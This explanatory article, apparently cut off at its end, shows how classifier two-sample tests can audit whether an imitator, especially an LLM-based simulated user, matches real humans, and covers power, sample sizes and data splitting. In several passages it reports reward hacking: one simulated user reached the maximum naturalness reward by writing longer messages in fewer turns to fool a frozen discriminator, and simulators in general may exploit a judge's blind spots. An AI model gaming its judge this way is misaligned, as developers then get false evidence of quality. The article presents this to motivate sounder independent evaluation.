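# Classifier two-sample tests as audits of how faithfully an imitator copies humans

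## Imitators, demonstrations and the idea of a new test after training

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a behaviour from recordings of a person carrying it out. Each recorded episode is called a demonstration, and the system is called an imitator. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) sets out the strict form of the problem, in which the learner has only a fixed set of demonstrations. It cannot ask the demonstrator for more, and no reward signal marks the good actions. Researchers have used imitation learning methods to predict the behaviour of taxi drivers and to plan the footsteps of four-legged robots.

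One way to check how faithfully a trained imitator copies humans is to train a new classifier (a program that sorts examples into classes) to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the humans'. The classifier's accuracy on examples it was not trained on then serves as the test statistic.

A simulated user is a language model that learns from recorded conversations between people and an AI assistant, then writes the person's side of new ones. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have simulated users converse with the models they are training or evaluating, so that they don't have to recruit people for every round. The simulated user is meant to match the full distribution of what humans write in a given context, including ambiguous, resistant and off-task messages. If it doesn't, an assistant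 tuned or ranked against it may do worse with real people, and the problem can go unnoticed.

UserLM-2.0, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, is a recent system of this kind. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) built it from an open language model with 8 billion parameters and 199,249 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The model receives a short description of what the user wants, writes the user's messages to an assistant, and ends the conversation when it has finished. One complete simulated conversation is called a rollout.

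The simulated user was first trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict the human's next message. Supervised learning of behaviour is called behavioural cloning, and Ho and Ermon describe its standard weakness. A small error takes the imitator into a situation that no demonstration covers, where its next action is worse, and the errors compound. In a conversation, one odd message draws an odd reply from the assistant, and the simulated user must then respond to something that no human in its data had to answer.

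### Training against a discriminator

Adversarial imitation addresses this by judging what the imitator does when it runs on its own. It adds a second network, the training discriminator, and alternates between training the two. The discriminator trains on a mixture of the imitator's rollouts and human demonstrations, and learns to output the probability that a piece of behaviour came from a human. That probability becomes the imitator's reward, so behaviour that the discriminator classes as human becomes more frequent. Ho and Ermon took the scheme from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

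Their discriminator judges single steps, each a situation paired with the action taken in it. The discriminator in UserLM-2.0 judges all of the user's messages in a conversation together, along with the task description. Gul and colleagues retrain it every 25 training steps, half on conversations from the latest 25 steps and half on older ones, and the simulated user earns the naturalness part of its reward whenever the discriminator's score exceeds 0.5. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), who built a simulated user for a mental-health chatbot in *DIAL*, state explicitly that such training aims to bring the discriminator's accuracy down towards random guessing.

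In theory, training should end at an equilibrium where, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything because imitator and human have become indistinguishable. A perfect copy forces every discriminator to chance, but a discriminator may also be at chance because it is too small, or too briefly trained, to detect a real difference. Or the imitator may have drifted into behaviour that this particular network happens to misclassify, which training encourages by rewarding every misclassified rollout. Accuracy near one half therefore does little to show whether the imitator has become faithful or has only adapted to one discriminator.

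When Gul and colleagues trained a simulated user against a discriminator that they never updated, it reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which uses a large language model as the judge that provides the reward, acknowledges that a simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

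### The audit

The remedy is to use a classifier that had no part in training the imitator. The auditor first freezes the imitator, here a simulated user, and has it hold a large number of conversations on the same kinds of task and with the same kind of assistant as in the human recordings. The auditor mixes these rollouts with an equal number of human conversations that the imitator never trained on, and sets part of the mixture aside. On the rest, the auditor trains a fresh classifier from scratch to label each conversation as human or simulated, then counts how often it labels the set-aside conversations correctly. Testing on set-aside conversations is necessary because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and score perfectly on them even when the two kinds of conversation don't differ.

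If the classifier's accuracy is well above one half, the imitator differs from the humans in some way the classifier could learn. Accuracy near one half means only that this classifier, with this much data, did not detect a difference.

Gul and colleagues did something close to this with UserLM-2.0. They trained a separate discriminator for each simulator they evaluated. On test conversations, the discriminators gave an average probability of "real" of 9.4% for UserLM-2.0 and 96.4% for humans (the human figure is averaged over the discriminators for all the simulators). A discriminator had rewarded the model during training for passing as human, but a later one still separated it easily from humans. Gul and colleagues gave their discriminators only the user's messages. When they included the assistant's replies, the simulated conversations became perfectly separable from the human ones, because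 the assistants in the two sets wrote in different styles, which has nothing to do with the simulated user.

The procedure predates the systems it is now used to audit. Jerome Friedman presented it at a conference on statistics in physics, in *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing* (2003). He wanted to test whether two sets of observations come from the same source when each observation consists of many measurements. Statisticians had good tests for a single measurement, but these lose power quickly as the number of measurements grows, because any finite sample is sparse in many dimensions. Friedman proposed to pool the two sets, label each observation by its origin, and train a classifier to predict the labels. The classifier gives each observation a single score, and a classical test can then compare the two sets of scores. He also pointed out that the classical test's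 usual error rates hold only if the scores come from data not used for training. Otherwise the analyst has to build the reference distribution by shuffling the labels and retraining many times.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) revived the idea in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, having found it relatively unexplored in machine learning. They replaced the second-stage test with the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and used the result to evaluate generative adversarial networks. They note that this amounts to training a fresh discriminator on fresh data, and that it may disagree with the original discriminator, which may have over-fitted to peculiarities of the generator's output. An audit of an imitator likewise trains a new classifier, but on behaviour instead of images.

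### What the test can report

A two-sample test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that both samples come from the same distribution. For the simulated user, this means that the imitator and the humans produce every possible conversation with exactly the same probability. The test can err by rejecting this hypothesis when it is true or by failing to reject it when it is false.

The test can report a difference when there is none. The chance of that error is the significance level, α, which the auditor fixes beforehand; Lopez-Paz and Oquab mostly use 0.05. The auditor needs this limit because guessing often looks like skill in small samples. A classifier that labels 100 conversations by coin flips gets 55 or more right about 18% of the time.

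The test can also miss a difference that exists. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given kind and size when there is one. The significance level alone does not ensure that power is high. For example, a procedure that ignored the data and reported a difference in a random 5% of audits would have a significance level of 0.05 and a power of only 0.05. Power depends on the difference in question, how well the classifier learns, and how many conversations are left for testing.

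Friedman cautions that the null hypothesis is seldom strictly true, so a test with a sufficiently flexible classifier will nearly always reject it given enough data. No one expects a language model to match a human population exactly. An auditor wants to know how large the difference is, so the test needs a unit for measuring it.

### Best accuracy and total variation distance

The natural measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same outcome. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a review of 118 ways to compare datasets.

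Suppose an auditor records only whether the user says thank you at the end of each conversation. In this invented example, humans do so in 30% of conversations and the simulated user does so in 50%. Humans and the simulated user differ by 0.2 in the probability of each of the two outcomes, so the total variation distance between them is 0.2.

With 100 human and 100 simulated conversations, the best rule labels a conversation with thanks "simulated" and one without "human", because thanks are more common in the simulated set. It gets 50 of the simulated conversations and 70 of the human ones right, or 60% of the 200. The opposite rule gets 40%, and giving every conversation the same label gets 50%. No other fixed rule exists, and choosing at random among these cannot beat the best of them. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.6, which is one half plus half of the 0.2 difference between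 the two sets' rates of thanks.

The same relation holds for any number of outcomes. Let P be the human distribution and Q the imitator's. Every classifier amounts to a set A of conversations that it labels "simulated". On balanced data its true accuracy is

½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(A) − P(A)).

The best classifier chooses A to make the gap Q(A) − P(A) as large as possible, and the largest such gap is by definition the total variation distance. So

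best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ · (total variation distance).

A classifier's advantage, a, is its true accuracy minus one half. The largest possible advantage is half the total variation distance, so the distance is at least 2a for any classifier. A true accuracy of 60% shows that the distance is at least 0.2. A true accuracy of 50% gives a lower bound of zero and no upper bound, because a better classifier might have done better. This asymmetry accounts for most of the difficulty in interpreting an audit that finds no difference.

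The distance also depends on what the classifier receives. In the conversations that Gul and colleagues analysed, 6.9% of human messages conveyed no part of the task, against 4.3% of UserLM-2.0's. A classifier that knew only whether a single message conveyed part of the task could reach at most 51.3% accuracy. More information can't lower that maximum, because the classifier can ignore what doesn't help. An imitator can therefore come close to humans on each of a dozen summary counts while its whole conversations remain easy to tell from human ones.

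### Human judges and task success

The audit resembles a Turing test with a classifier as the judge. In the usual version for simulated users, human judges read two conversations and pick out the simulated one. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, consider this the gold standard, though expensive. Zhu and colleagues ran such a test with 100 pairs per simulator, using judges from their own team who already knew the simulators' habits. The judges were right 67% of the time before adversarial training and 55% after three rounds of it. With 100 pairs, each figure is uncertain by several percentage points, but a decline is plausible.

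A human judge relies on a general sense of how people write and reads one or two conversations at a time. The classifier learns from a large labelled sample of this particular imitator's output, so it can pick up faults that exist only across the sample. If a simulated user returned the same convincing conversation every time, it would fool any judge who read it once, but a classifier would learn to recognise it almost immediately. Kang and colleagues similarly note that a simulator that keeps producing similar messages can look reasonable in isolation and still model a population poorly. The classifier also picks up differences that people do not mind. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that their tests separated generated images from photographs almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because of faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels.

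Task success is an even less direct measure of how faithfully an imitator copies humans. A simulated user succeeds by conveying the whole request to the assistant, which Gul and colleagues score as coverage, the share of the task's parts that the user's messages include. They prompted GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI assistant model, to act as a user. It covered 79.7% of the parts, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed as natural, even though a pass required a score of 0.5 or more from just one of three detectors.

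A simulated user's success rate can fall as it becomes more like a human. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of task-oriented dialogues between people, Zhu and colleagues found that a simulated user built by prompting alone completed 99.1% of its conversations. The fine-tuned version completed 98.3%. Three rounds of adversarial training lowered that to 93.0% while moving its messages closer to the human ones on a measure of distributional similarity. The scoring counted a conversation as a success when the simulator treated it as complete, without checking the system's answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unrealistic simulators inflate the success rate by accepting whatever they get.

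## How the test is run

Suppose the auditor of a simulated user has 2,000 demonstrations and 2,000 rollouts. The auditor labels each demonstration 0 and each rollout 1, shuffles the 4,000 conversations, and splits them into a training set and a test set. A fresh classifier trained on the training set then estimates the probability that each test conversation is simulated. The auditor counts an estimate above 0.5 as a prediction of "simulated".

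The auditor converts the classifier's accuracy on the n test conversations into a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below α, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

More training data makes a better classifier, and more test data makes its measured accuracy more certain, so the split is a compromise. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, found that an even split works well in practice. Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, ran their standard classifier tests with five sevenths of the data for training, one seventh for deciding when to stop training, and one seventh for testing.

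The auditor can try any number of classifiers on the training part, but trying them on the test part and reporting the best one is a mistake because it makes a false alarm more likely. If ten classifiers each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%.

### From accuracy to p-value

If the imitator and the humans have the same distribution, a conversation contains no information about its label. The classifier then labels each conversation correctly with probability ½, so the number of correct labels among n conversations follows a Binomial(n, ½) distribution, like the number of heads in n fair coin flips. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n).

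Suppose the classifier labels 530 of 1,000 test conversations correctly. Chance predicts 500, with a standard deviation of 15.8, so

z = (530 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 1.90,

and the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. At α = 0.05 the auditor rejects the null hypothesis; 527 correct labels would have been just enough. The calculation is one-sided because only accuracy above chance is evidence of a difference. A two-sided calculation would give about 0.06 and no rejection, so the auditor has to choose between them before seeing the data.

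This result is statistically significant, but it gives little information about how large the difference is. The 95% lower confidence bound on the true accuracy is about 50.4%, which guarantees only that the total variation distance is at least about 0.01.

The binomial calculation is valid for any classifier. A poor classifier lowers the test's power but does not change the false-alarm rate. Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked this rate by drawing both samples from the same normal distribution. They used sample sizes from 25 to 10,000 and ran the test 100 times at each size. The share of false alarms stayed at or below 5%, apart from random variation.

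### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test replaces the binomial formula with a reference distribution built from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels are arbitrary, so the auditor can shuffle them, recompute the statistic, and repeat this several hundred times. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

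With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. Shuffling works for any statistic, including ones with no known null distribution.

The faster version keeps the trained classifier fixed and shuffles only the labels of the test conversations. Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, recommend this because the scores never change, so a few hundred shuffles take almost no computing time. The slower version shuffles the labels of the whole dataset and retrains the classifier each time. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) argues for repeating the whole procedure after each shuffle, though it offers no formal analysis and predicts that the results will differ little from those of the ordinary split-sample test. If training takes ten minutes, 500 retrainings take about three and a half days.

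Retraining is worthwhile when the auditor wants to avoid splitting the data into training and test sets. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, avoid the split with a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. Any given observation is left out of the training data for about a third of the trees, and those trees can classify it as if it were held out. Every observation then serves for both training and testing. Because the resulting predictions depend on one another, there is no simple formula for judging whether the error is lower than chance, so Hediger and colleagues retrain the forest on shuffled labels and recompute the error. In their simulations, this test had substantially more power than one that splits the data.

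Shuffling the labels doesn't make accuracy on the training examples a useful measure. A flexible classifier can reach 100% on both the real labels and every shuffled set, so comparing them can't show whether the two samples differ (*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, 2016).

### Statistics other than accuracy

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it discards information because a classifier score of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. Accuracy can also take only a few values in a small test set. With 20 test conversations, 14 correct labels give a p-value of 0.058 and 15 give 0.021, so a test with a nominal level of 0.05 has an actual level of 0.021 and loses power.

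Raw accuracy is also misleading when the two groups differ in size. If the test set holds 3,000 rollouts and 1,000 demonstrations, a classifier that labels everything "simulated" is right 75% of the time. The random-forest test of Hediger and colleagues instead uses the error rate within each class. If the null hypothesis is true, a classifier that labels a share s of all conversations "simulated" gets s of the demonstrations and 1 − s of the rollouts wrong. These error rates sum to one whatever the group sizes, so the auditor tests whether their average is below one half.

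Averaging the class-wise errors can help even when the two groups are the same size. In the earlier example, the classifier labels 530 of 1,000 conversations correctly, with 500 of each kind. If it labels most conversations "human", it might get 415 demonstrations and 115 rollouts right. The class-wise errors are then 17% and 77%, and their average is 47%, the same as the overall error. But error rates far from 50% vary less from sample to sample, so the standard error falls from 1.58 to 1.26 percentage points. The z-value rises from 1.90 to 2.38, and the p-value falls to about 0.009. Hediger and colleagues prove that the class-wise test always has at least as much power as the overall one.

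Unequal group sizes also cause a problem in training. If nine in ten conversations are simulated, a classifier that minimises its overall error will label a conversation "human" only when the evidence outweighs nine-to-one odds, which may never happen. Hediger and colleagues show that a test built on such a classifier can miss a real difference no matter how much data there is. Moving the cutoff away from 0.5 fixes the problem.

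Cheng and Cloninger use the logit, the logarithm of a score's odds. A score of 0.51 has a logit of 0.04 and a score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.6. Their statistic is the average logit of one group minus the average logit of the other, so confident correct scores count for much more than marginal ones. This statistic outperformed accuracy in their experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits, but a few extreme scores can dominate the average.

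Chen and Lei use a rank statistic. They pair every test demonstration with every test rollout and compute the share of pairs in which the rollout has the higher score. This share is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is 0.5 when the scores don't separate the groups and 1 when they separate them perfectly. *On Ranking-based Tests of Independence* (2024) notes that the AUC is a rescaled version of the Mann-Whitney statistic, which is used in a classical rank test. It also notes that when the two groups' scores have the same distribution, the distribution of the AUC doesn't depend on what that shared distribution is.

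The AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff. If a badly calibrated classifier scores every conversation below 0.5 but always scores rollouts higher than demonstrations, its accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 is 50%, but its AUC is 1.

An AUC of 0.6 is weaker evidence of distance than an accuracy of 0.6, though. If a classifier scores two human conversations drawn at random, each is equally likely to score higher (with ties broken at random). Replacing one of them with a rollout changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance, so that distance is at least the AUC minus one half. An AUC of 0.6 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.1, and an accuracy of 0.6 implies at least 0.2. The best possible AUC is never lower than the best possible accuracy, but it can be much higher. In one of Chen and Lei's simulations, the distance was about 0.69, so accuracy could not exceed about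 85%, while the best AUC was about 0.95.

No statistic is best against every kind of difference. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026) compares 36 methods on simulated data and proposes combinations of four to six. In 90% to 95% of the scenarios, at least one method in the combination was almost as good as the best of the 36. The datasets had at most 50 numeric variables and 1,000 observations, so the rankings may not carry over to text. An auditor who runs several tests has to divide the significance level among them, for example by running five tests at 0.01 each.

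### What counts as one observation

The binomial distribution assumes that the test examples are independent, but messages in one conversation are not, because they share a writer, a topic and a mood, and each responds to what came before. This dependence matters most for classifiers that judge single steps, as Ho and Ermon's training discriminator does, because a few episodes then yield thousands of test examples.

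Suppose ten people write 100 messages each, and the auditor randomly assigns five people to group A and five to group B. Both groups come from the same population, so any reported difference is a false alarm. Half of the people in this population type entirely in lower case, and the other half never do. The classifier was trained on other people and learned by chance to treat lower case as a sign of group A. For each of the ten people, it gets all 100 messages right or all 100 wrong, with equal probability.

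If ten people each contribute 100 observations, the classifier may label all of a person's observations correctly or all of them incorrectly. An auditor who treats the 1,000 observations as independent needs only 527 correct labels to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Being right about six of the ten people gives 600 correct labels, a z-value of 6.3 and a p-value below one in a billion. But a classifier that guesses at random for each person is right about six or more of them with probability 386/1,024, so the test's false alarm rate is about 38% instead of 5%.

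Real habits are less absolute, but even weak dependence raises the false-alarm rate. Let r be the correlation between the classifier's correctness on two messages by the same person. With m messages per person, this correlation multiplies the variance of the accuracy by 1 + (m − 1)r. For m = 100 and r = 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the 1,000 messages are equivalent to about 92 independent ones, and the false-alarm rate is roughly 31%. With r = 0.01, the false-alarm rate is still roughly 12%.

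The damage is worse if the auditor shuffles messages rather than people before splitting, because each person then appears in both the training and test parts. The classifier can learn to recognise the ten individuals, and with them their group labels, and may reach nearly perfect accuracy even when the groups don't differ.

So the unit of the test has to be the episode, or the person when one person contributed several episodes. All of a person's data goes into the same part of the split. The auditor can still use a classifier that scores single messages if the scores are averaged into one number per person before the test. A permutation test must also shuffle labels by person. In the example this leaves ten observations, and the classifier must get at least nine right for a p-value below 0.05. Recording more messages from the same people makes each person's score more precise but doesn't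 add observations. With three people in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.05.

Generating more rollouts doesn't solve this either. An auditor can easily produce 10,000 of them, but the comparison is still only as good as the sample of people.

### Matching the starting contexts

Even a perfect copy of human behaviour will fail the test if the auditor gives it different situations from those the humans faced. Suppose 40% of the human conversations are about programming, compared with 60% of the simulated user's tasks. A classifier that learned only to detect programming would be right 60% of the time, with a tiny p-value in a large sample, and the result would have nothing to do with how the simulator writes.

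Chen and Lei evaluate models that label images, such as handwritten digits. For each image they have one real label and draw a second from the model's predicted probabilities. The classifier has to distinguish the real image-label pairs from the generated ones. Both groups contain the same images, so they can differ only in their labels. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, the test distinguished between two models that were both 95% accurate. With 95% confidence, the best AUC was at least 0.62 for one and at least 0.514 for the other.

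In an audit of a simulated user, the image corresponds to the task description and everything else that is fixed before the first message. The auditor takes each held-out human conversation, gives the simulator the same task and the same assistant, and records what the simulator does. Later situations can't match because each depends on earlier messages, and the audit should count it as a difference when a simulator steers conversations into situations where humans rarely end up. But the assistant's writing style must be the same in the human and simulated conversations, for the reason Gul and colleagues found when their classifier saw the assistant's replies.

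Each demonstration and its matched rollout form a pair, which must stay together when the auditor splits the data into training and test parts. Otherwise the classifier may learn from a human conversation in the training part to associate its task with the label "human", and then mislabel the rollout for the same task in the test part. This pushes accuracy below one half and can hide a real difference. Chen and Lei keep each image and its two labels together for the same reason. They also give theoretical evidence, for one standard type of sparse regression, that ordinary classifiers learn about as well from paired samples as from independent ones. In a permutation test, the auditor swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs.

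### Comparing humans with humans

Two groups of people may differ if they came from different websites, countries or years, and a classifier can detect those differences too. An accuracy of 56% against an imitator is therefore hard to interpret until the auditor knows what accuracy the same procedure gives for two groups of humans.

One baseline divides the people at random into two groups and runs the entire audit on them, from the split to the p-value. Over a few hundred repetitions with new random divisions, the audit should report a difference in about 5% of runs at α = 0.05. A much higher rate means the auditor has treated dependent data as independent or let information leak between training and test data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran a similar control on real data. Their neural-network test reported a difference in 0.2% of runs when both samples came from the same category of machine learning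 papers. The rate was also 0.2% for photographs of faces drawn from one common pool, and the test detected the difference between positive and negative expressions in 99.7% of runs.

The other version compares human groups that differ in some ordinary way, such as people recorded in spring and people recorded in autumn. Here, accuracy above chance reflects a difference between the groups of people. If the classifier separates the two human groups with 55% accuracy and the imitator from humans with 56% accuracy, then the imitator is about as easy to tell from humans as the spring group is from the autumn group. The imitator may still differ from people in other ways than the groups differ from each other, because the classifier may rely on different features in the two comparisons.

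Both versions of the baseline leave less human data for each group than the main audit has. A classifier with less training data is usually weaker, which would make humans look more alike than they are. For a fair comparison, the auditor has to rerun the audit of the imitator with as many people in each group as the baseline has.

### Cross-fitting

A single split wastes data, because the classifier trains on only one part and the result is based only on the other. In *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022) compared datasets of astronomical objects and found that classifier tests missed many more differences than a test that used the full sample. They suggest the split may be the cause.

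Cross-fitting recovers much of the loss. The auditor divides the 4,000 conversations into five folds of 800, trains a classifier on four of them, and scores the fifth. The auditor repeats this until each fold has been held out once, so every conversation has a score from a classifier that never trained on it. The auditor then computes the statistic within each fold and averages the five results. Each classifier trains on 3,200 conversations instead of the 2,000 that an even split allows, and all 4,000 count in the test. As before, all of one person's conversations must be in the same fold, and so must the two conversations in each matched pair.

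The five classifiers share most of their training data, so their errors are related. Chen and Lei prove that the usual normal approximation still holds if the classifier is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training example changes its scores by an amount that shrinks slightly faster than 1/√n. In simulations with logistic regression, five folds and samples of 1,000 to 3,000, their cross-fitted test raised false alarms in 3.6% to 5.2% of 500 runs, close to the intended 5%. It also detected differences more often than a test using an even split of the data at every sample size.

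Work on related statistical problems also finds drawbacks in relying on a single split. *MATCH* (2026) proves that cross-fitting gives its test strictly more power than a single split against small differences in large samples. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) rates the single split low on both power and reproducibility. *AICO* (2025) calls the reproducibility problem a "split lottery", in which an unlucky division of the data decides the outcome. It finds five folds sufficient in practice. It also notes that if the auditor computes a p-value for each fold and corrects for multiple tests, adding folds leaves less data for each test and makes the correction harsher.

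The stability condition is harder to establish for a large neural network than for logistic regression, because the network's scores can change noticeably with the random numbers used in training. Shuffling the labels and retraining avoids the need for this condition, but five folds and 500 shuffles require 2,500 training runs. If the classifier takes a lot of compute to train, a single split is safer when there is enough data. When there isn't, cross-fitting is a reasonable alternative, with a human-against-human test to check the false-alarm rate.

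### Stopping early

All of these tests assume that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. Because human conversations are expensive to collect, an auditor may want to test after every hundred and stop once the p-value falls below 0.05. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall false-alarm rate rises above 5%.

Pandeva and colleagues solve this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. The auditor collects conversations in batches, trains the classifier on all earlier batches, and scores the new one. In a balanced batch, each conversation multiplies a running product by the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, divided by ½. A probability of 0.6 multiplies the product by 1.2, and 0.4 multiplies it by 0.8. If the labels are coin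 flips, these factors average to 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most α. With a classifier that always gives one label a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, the product reaches 20 after about 150 conversations on average. Every batch except the first is used as test data before it joins the training data.

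On photographs of facial expressions, this test had less power than ordinary classifier tests when samples were small, but it was the first to reach full power as they grew. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Batches of 16 or 32 needed the fewest examples, while with batches of 8, training sometimes became unstable and power fell. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) adjusts how much each score can move the total according to how well the classifier has been predicting, which protects the total while the classifier is still poor. Such methods usually have less power than a test whose sample size is fixed in advance. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) claims that this loss is avoidable and offers a way to convert any fixed-sample test into one that can be stopped at any time. In all of these methods, new batches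 must come from new people, because another hundred conversations from the same ten volunteers would reintroduce the dependence that inflates false alarms.

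## How much difference the test can detect

Before collecting human conversations, an auditor needs to know how small a difference the planned test would detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derived a formula that gives the test's power for any assumed classifier accuracy.

The derivation uses two normal approximations to the classifier's measured accuracy on n test conversations. The first, which also gives the p-value, applies when the imitator and the humans don't differ, and has mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). The second applies when they differ and the trained classifier has a true accuracy of ½ + a. Each predicted label is then correct with probability ½ + a, so the measured accuracy has mean ½ + a and variance (½ + a)(½ − a)/n = (¼ − a²)/n.

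The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the measured accuracy exceeds

½ + z / (2√n),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.05, z is 1.645. The power is the probability of exceeding this threshold when the mean is ½ + a. That mean lies a − z/(2√n) above the threshold. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation, √(¼ − a²)/√n, gives

power = Φ( (a√n − z/2) / √(¼ − a²) ),

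where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 53% and the auditor has 1,000 test conversations. The threshold is 52.6%, and the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.58 percentage points. The true accuracy is therefore 0.25 standard deviations above the threshold, and the power is Φ(0.25), or about 0.60. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.59, so about 40% of such audits would miss the difference. The earlier result of 530 correct labels out of 1,000, with its p-value of 0.03, therefore looks less secure. If 53% is the classifier's true accuracy, a repeat with 1,000 new conversations would fail to reach significance just as often.

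The sample size in the formula is the number of independent conversations. If the 1,000 test items are messages from ten people and carry only as much information as 92 independent items, the power falls to about 14%.

### Sample sizes

Solving the formula for n gives the number of test conversations needed:

n = ( (z/2 + w√(¼ − a²)) / a )²,

where w is 0 for 50% power, 0.842 for 80% and 1.645 for 95%. At α = 0.05 the approximate numbers are as follows.

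| True accuracy | Distance is at least | 50% power | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 6,800 | 15,500 | 27,100 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 1,700 | 3,900 | 6,800 |
| 53% | 0.06 | 750 | 1,700 | 3,000 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 270 | 620 | 1,080 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 68 | 150 | 270 |

Half of these test conversations are human, and the auditor needs more for training. Halving the classifier's advantage over chance quadruples the number of test conversations required. Testing at α = 0.01 instead of 0.05 takes about 62% more test conversations for 80% power. With 100 human conversations and 100 rollouts to test on, the classifier's true accuracy has to be about 59% for 80% power at α = 0.05, which means a total variation distance of at least 0.17.

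The table depends on the accuracy of the classifier the auditor trains, which may be well below the best possible. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example with artificial data in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*. They made one distribution from another by replacing 10% of it with a narrow cluster of values, so the distance between the two is at most 0.1 and no classifier can exceed 55% accuracy. Their classifier, which labels each point by its nearest neighbours, reached 53.1%. For 80% power, an auditor would need about 1,600 test examples with that classifier but about 620 with one that reached 55%.

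### Training data against test data

Moving a conversation from the test set to the training set tends to raise a in the power formula but lowers n. Lopez-Paz and Oquab relate this tradeoff to the choice of classifier. A flexible classifier can find complicated patterns that a simple one misses, but it needs more training data, which leaves less for testing.

A formula for a simple classifier shows how the two effects balance. Fisher's linear discriminant separates two groups with a flat boundary between their average values. Suppose that each conversation is a list of d independent, normally distributed measurements with the same spread in both groups, and let Ψ be the distance between the group averages in standard deviations. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* gives the expected accuracy after training on m examples per group as

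Φ( (Ψ/2) / √(1 + 2d/(mΨ²)) ).

As an example, suppose there are 100 measurements, Ψ = 0.3, and 2,000 conversations of each kind. With unlimited training data, the accuracy would be 56%. Putting the formula's accuracy into the power formula gives the following results for different splits.

| Share used for training | Expected accuracy | Test conversations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.7% | 3,600 | 0.66 |
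| 25% | 52.6% | 3,000 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 53.3% | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 53.8% | 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 54.0% | 400 | 0.48 |

The most accurate classifier gives the weakest test here, because only 400 conversations remain to measure its accuracy.

When training data is scarce, this classifier's advantage grows roughly with the square root of the training set's size. The noise in the measured accuracy shrinks with the square root of the test set's size. Power therefore depends on √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of data used for training, and an even split does well because this is largest at s = 1/2. This agrees with what Chen and Lei found in practice. Once the classifier is close to its best possible accuracy, more training adds little, and the auditor gains more by moving conversations to the test set.

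Small differences in real data are especially hard to detect with too few training examples. Lu and colleagues compared recordings from self-driving cars' road tests, each reduced to 64 numbers, while keeping the driving software fixed. A classifier told recordings from two regions apart with 66.5% accuracy, but reached only about 53% on recordings from two different weeks in one region. When they varied the number of training examples and kept the test set at 4,000, the accuracy between regions stayed comparatively stable. The accuracy between weeks averaged 52.6% across training sizes and repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Significance at the 5% level takes about 51.3% with that test set, so a result one standard deviation below the average, 50.5%, would have missed the difference.

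A more flexible classifier is not always better. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and saw no significant improvement from adding more. Their datasets were much simpler than conversations, though.

### Why repeated audits can disagree

Two auditors with the same data can get different results because training a neural network involves chance. According to Cheng and Cloninger, an ideally trained classifier would learn the logarithm of the ratio between each example's probabilities under the two distributions. They write that an actual network falls short of this because it may be unable to represent the ideal function, the training sample is finite, and the training procedure may miss the best available solution. The test's power depends on how well the learned function separates the two groups compared with the noise in the test statistic.

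Lu and colleagues divide the variance of the measured accuracy into two parts:

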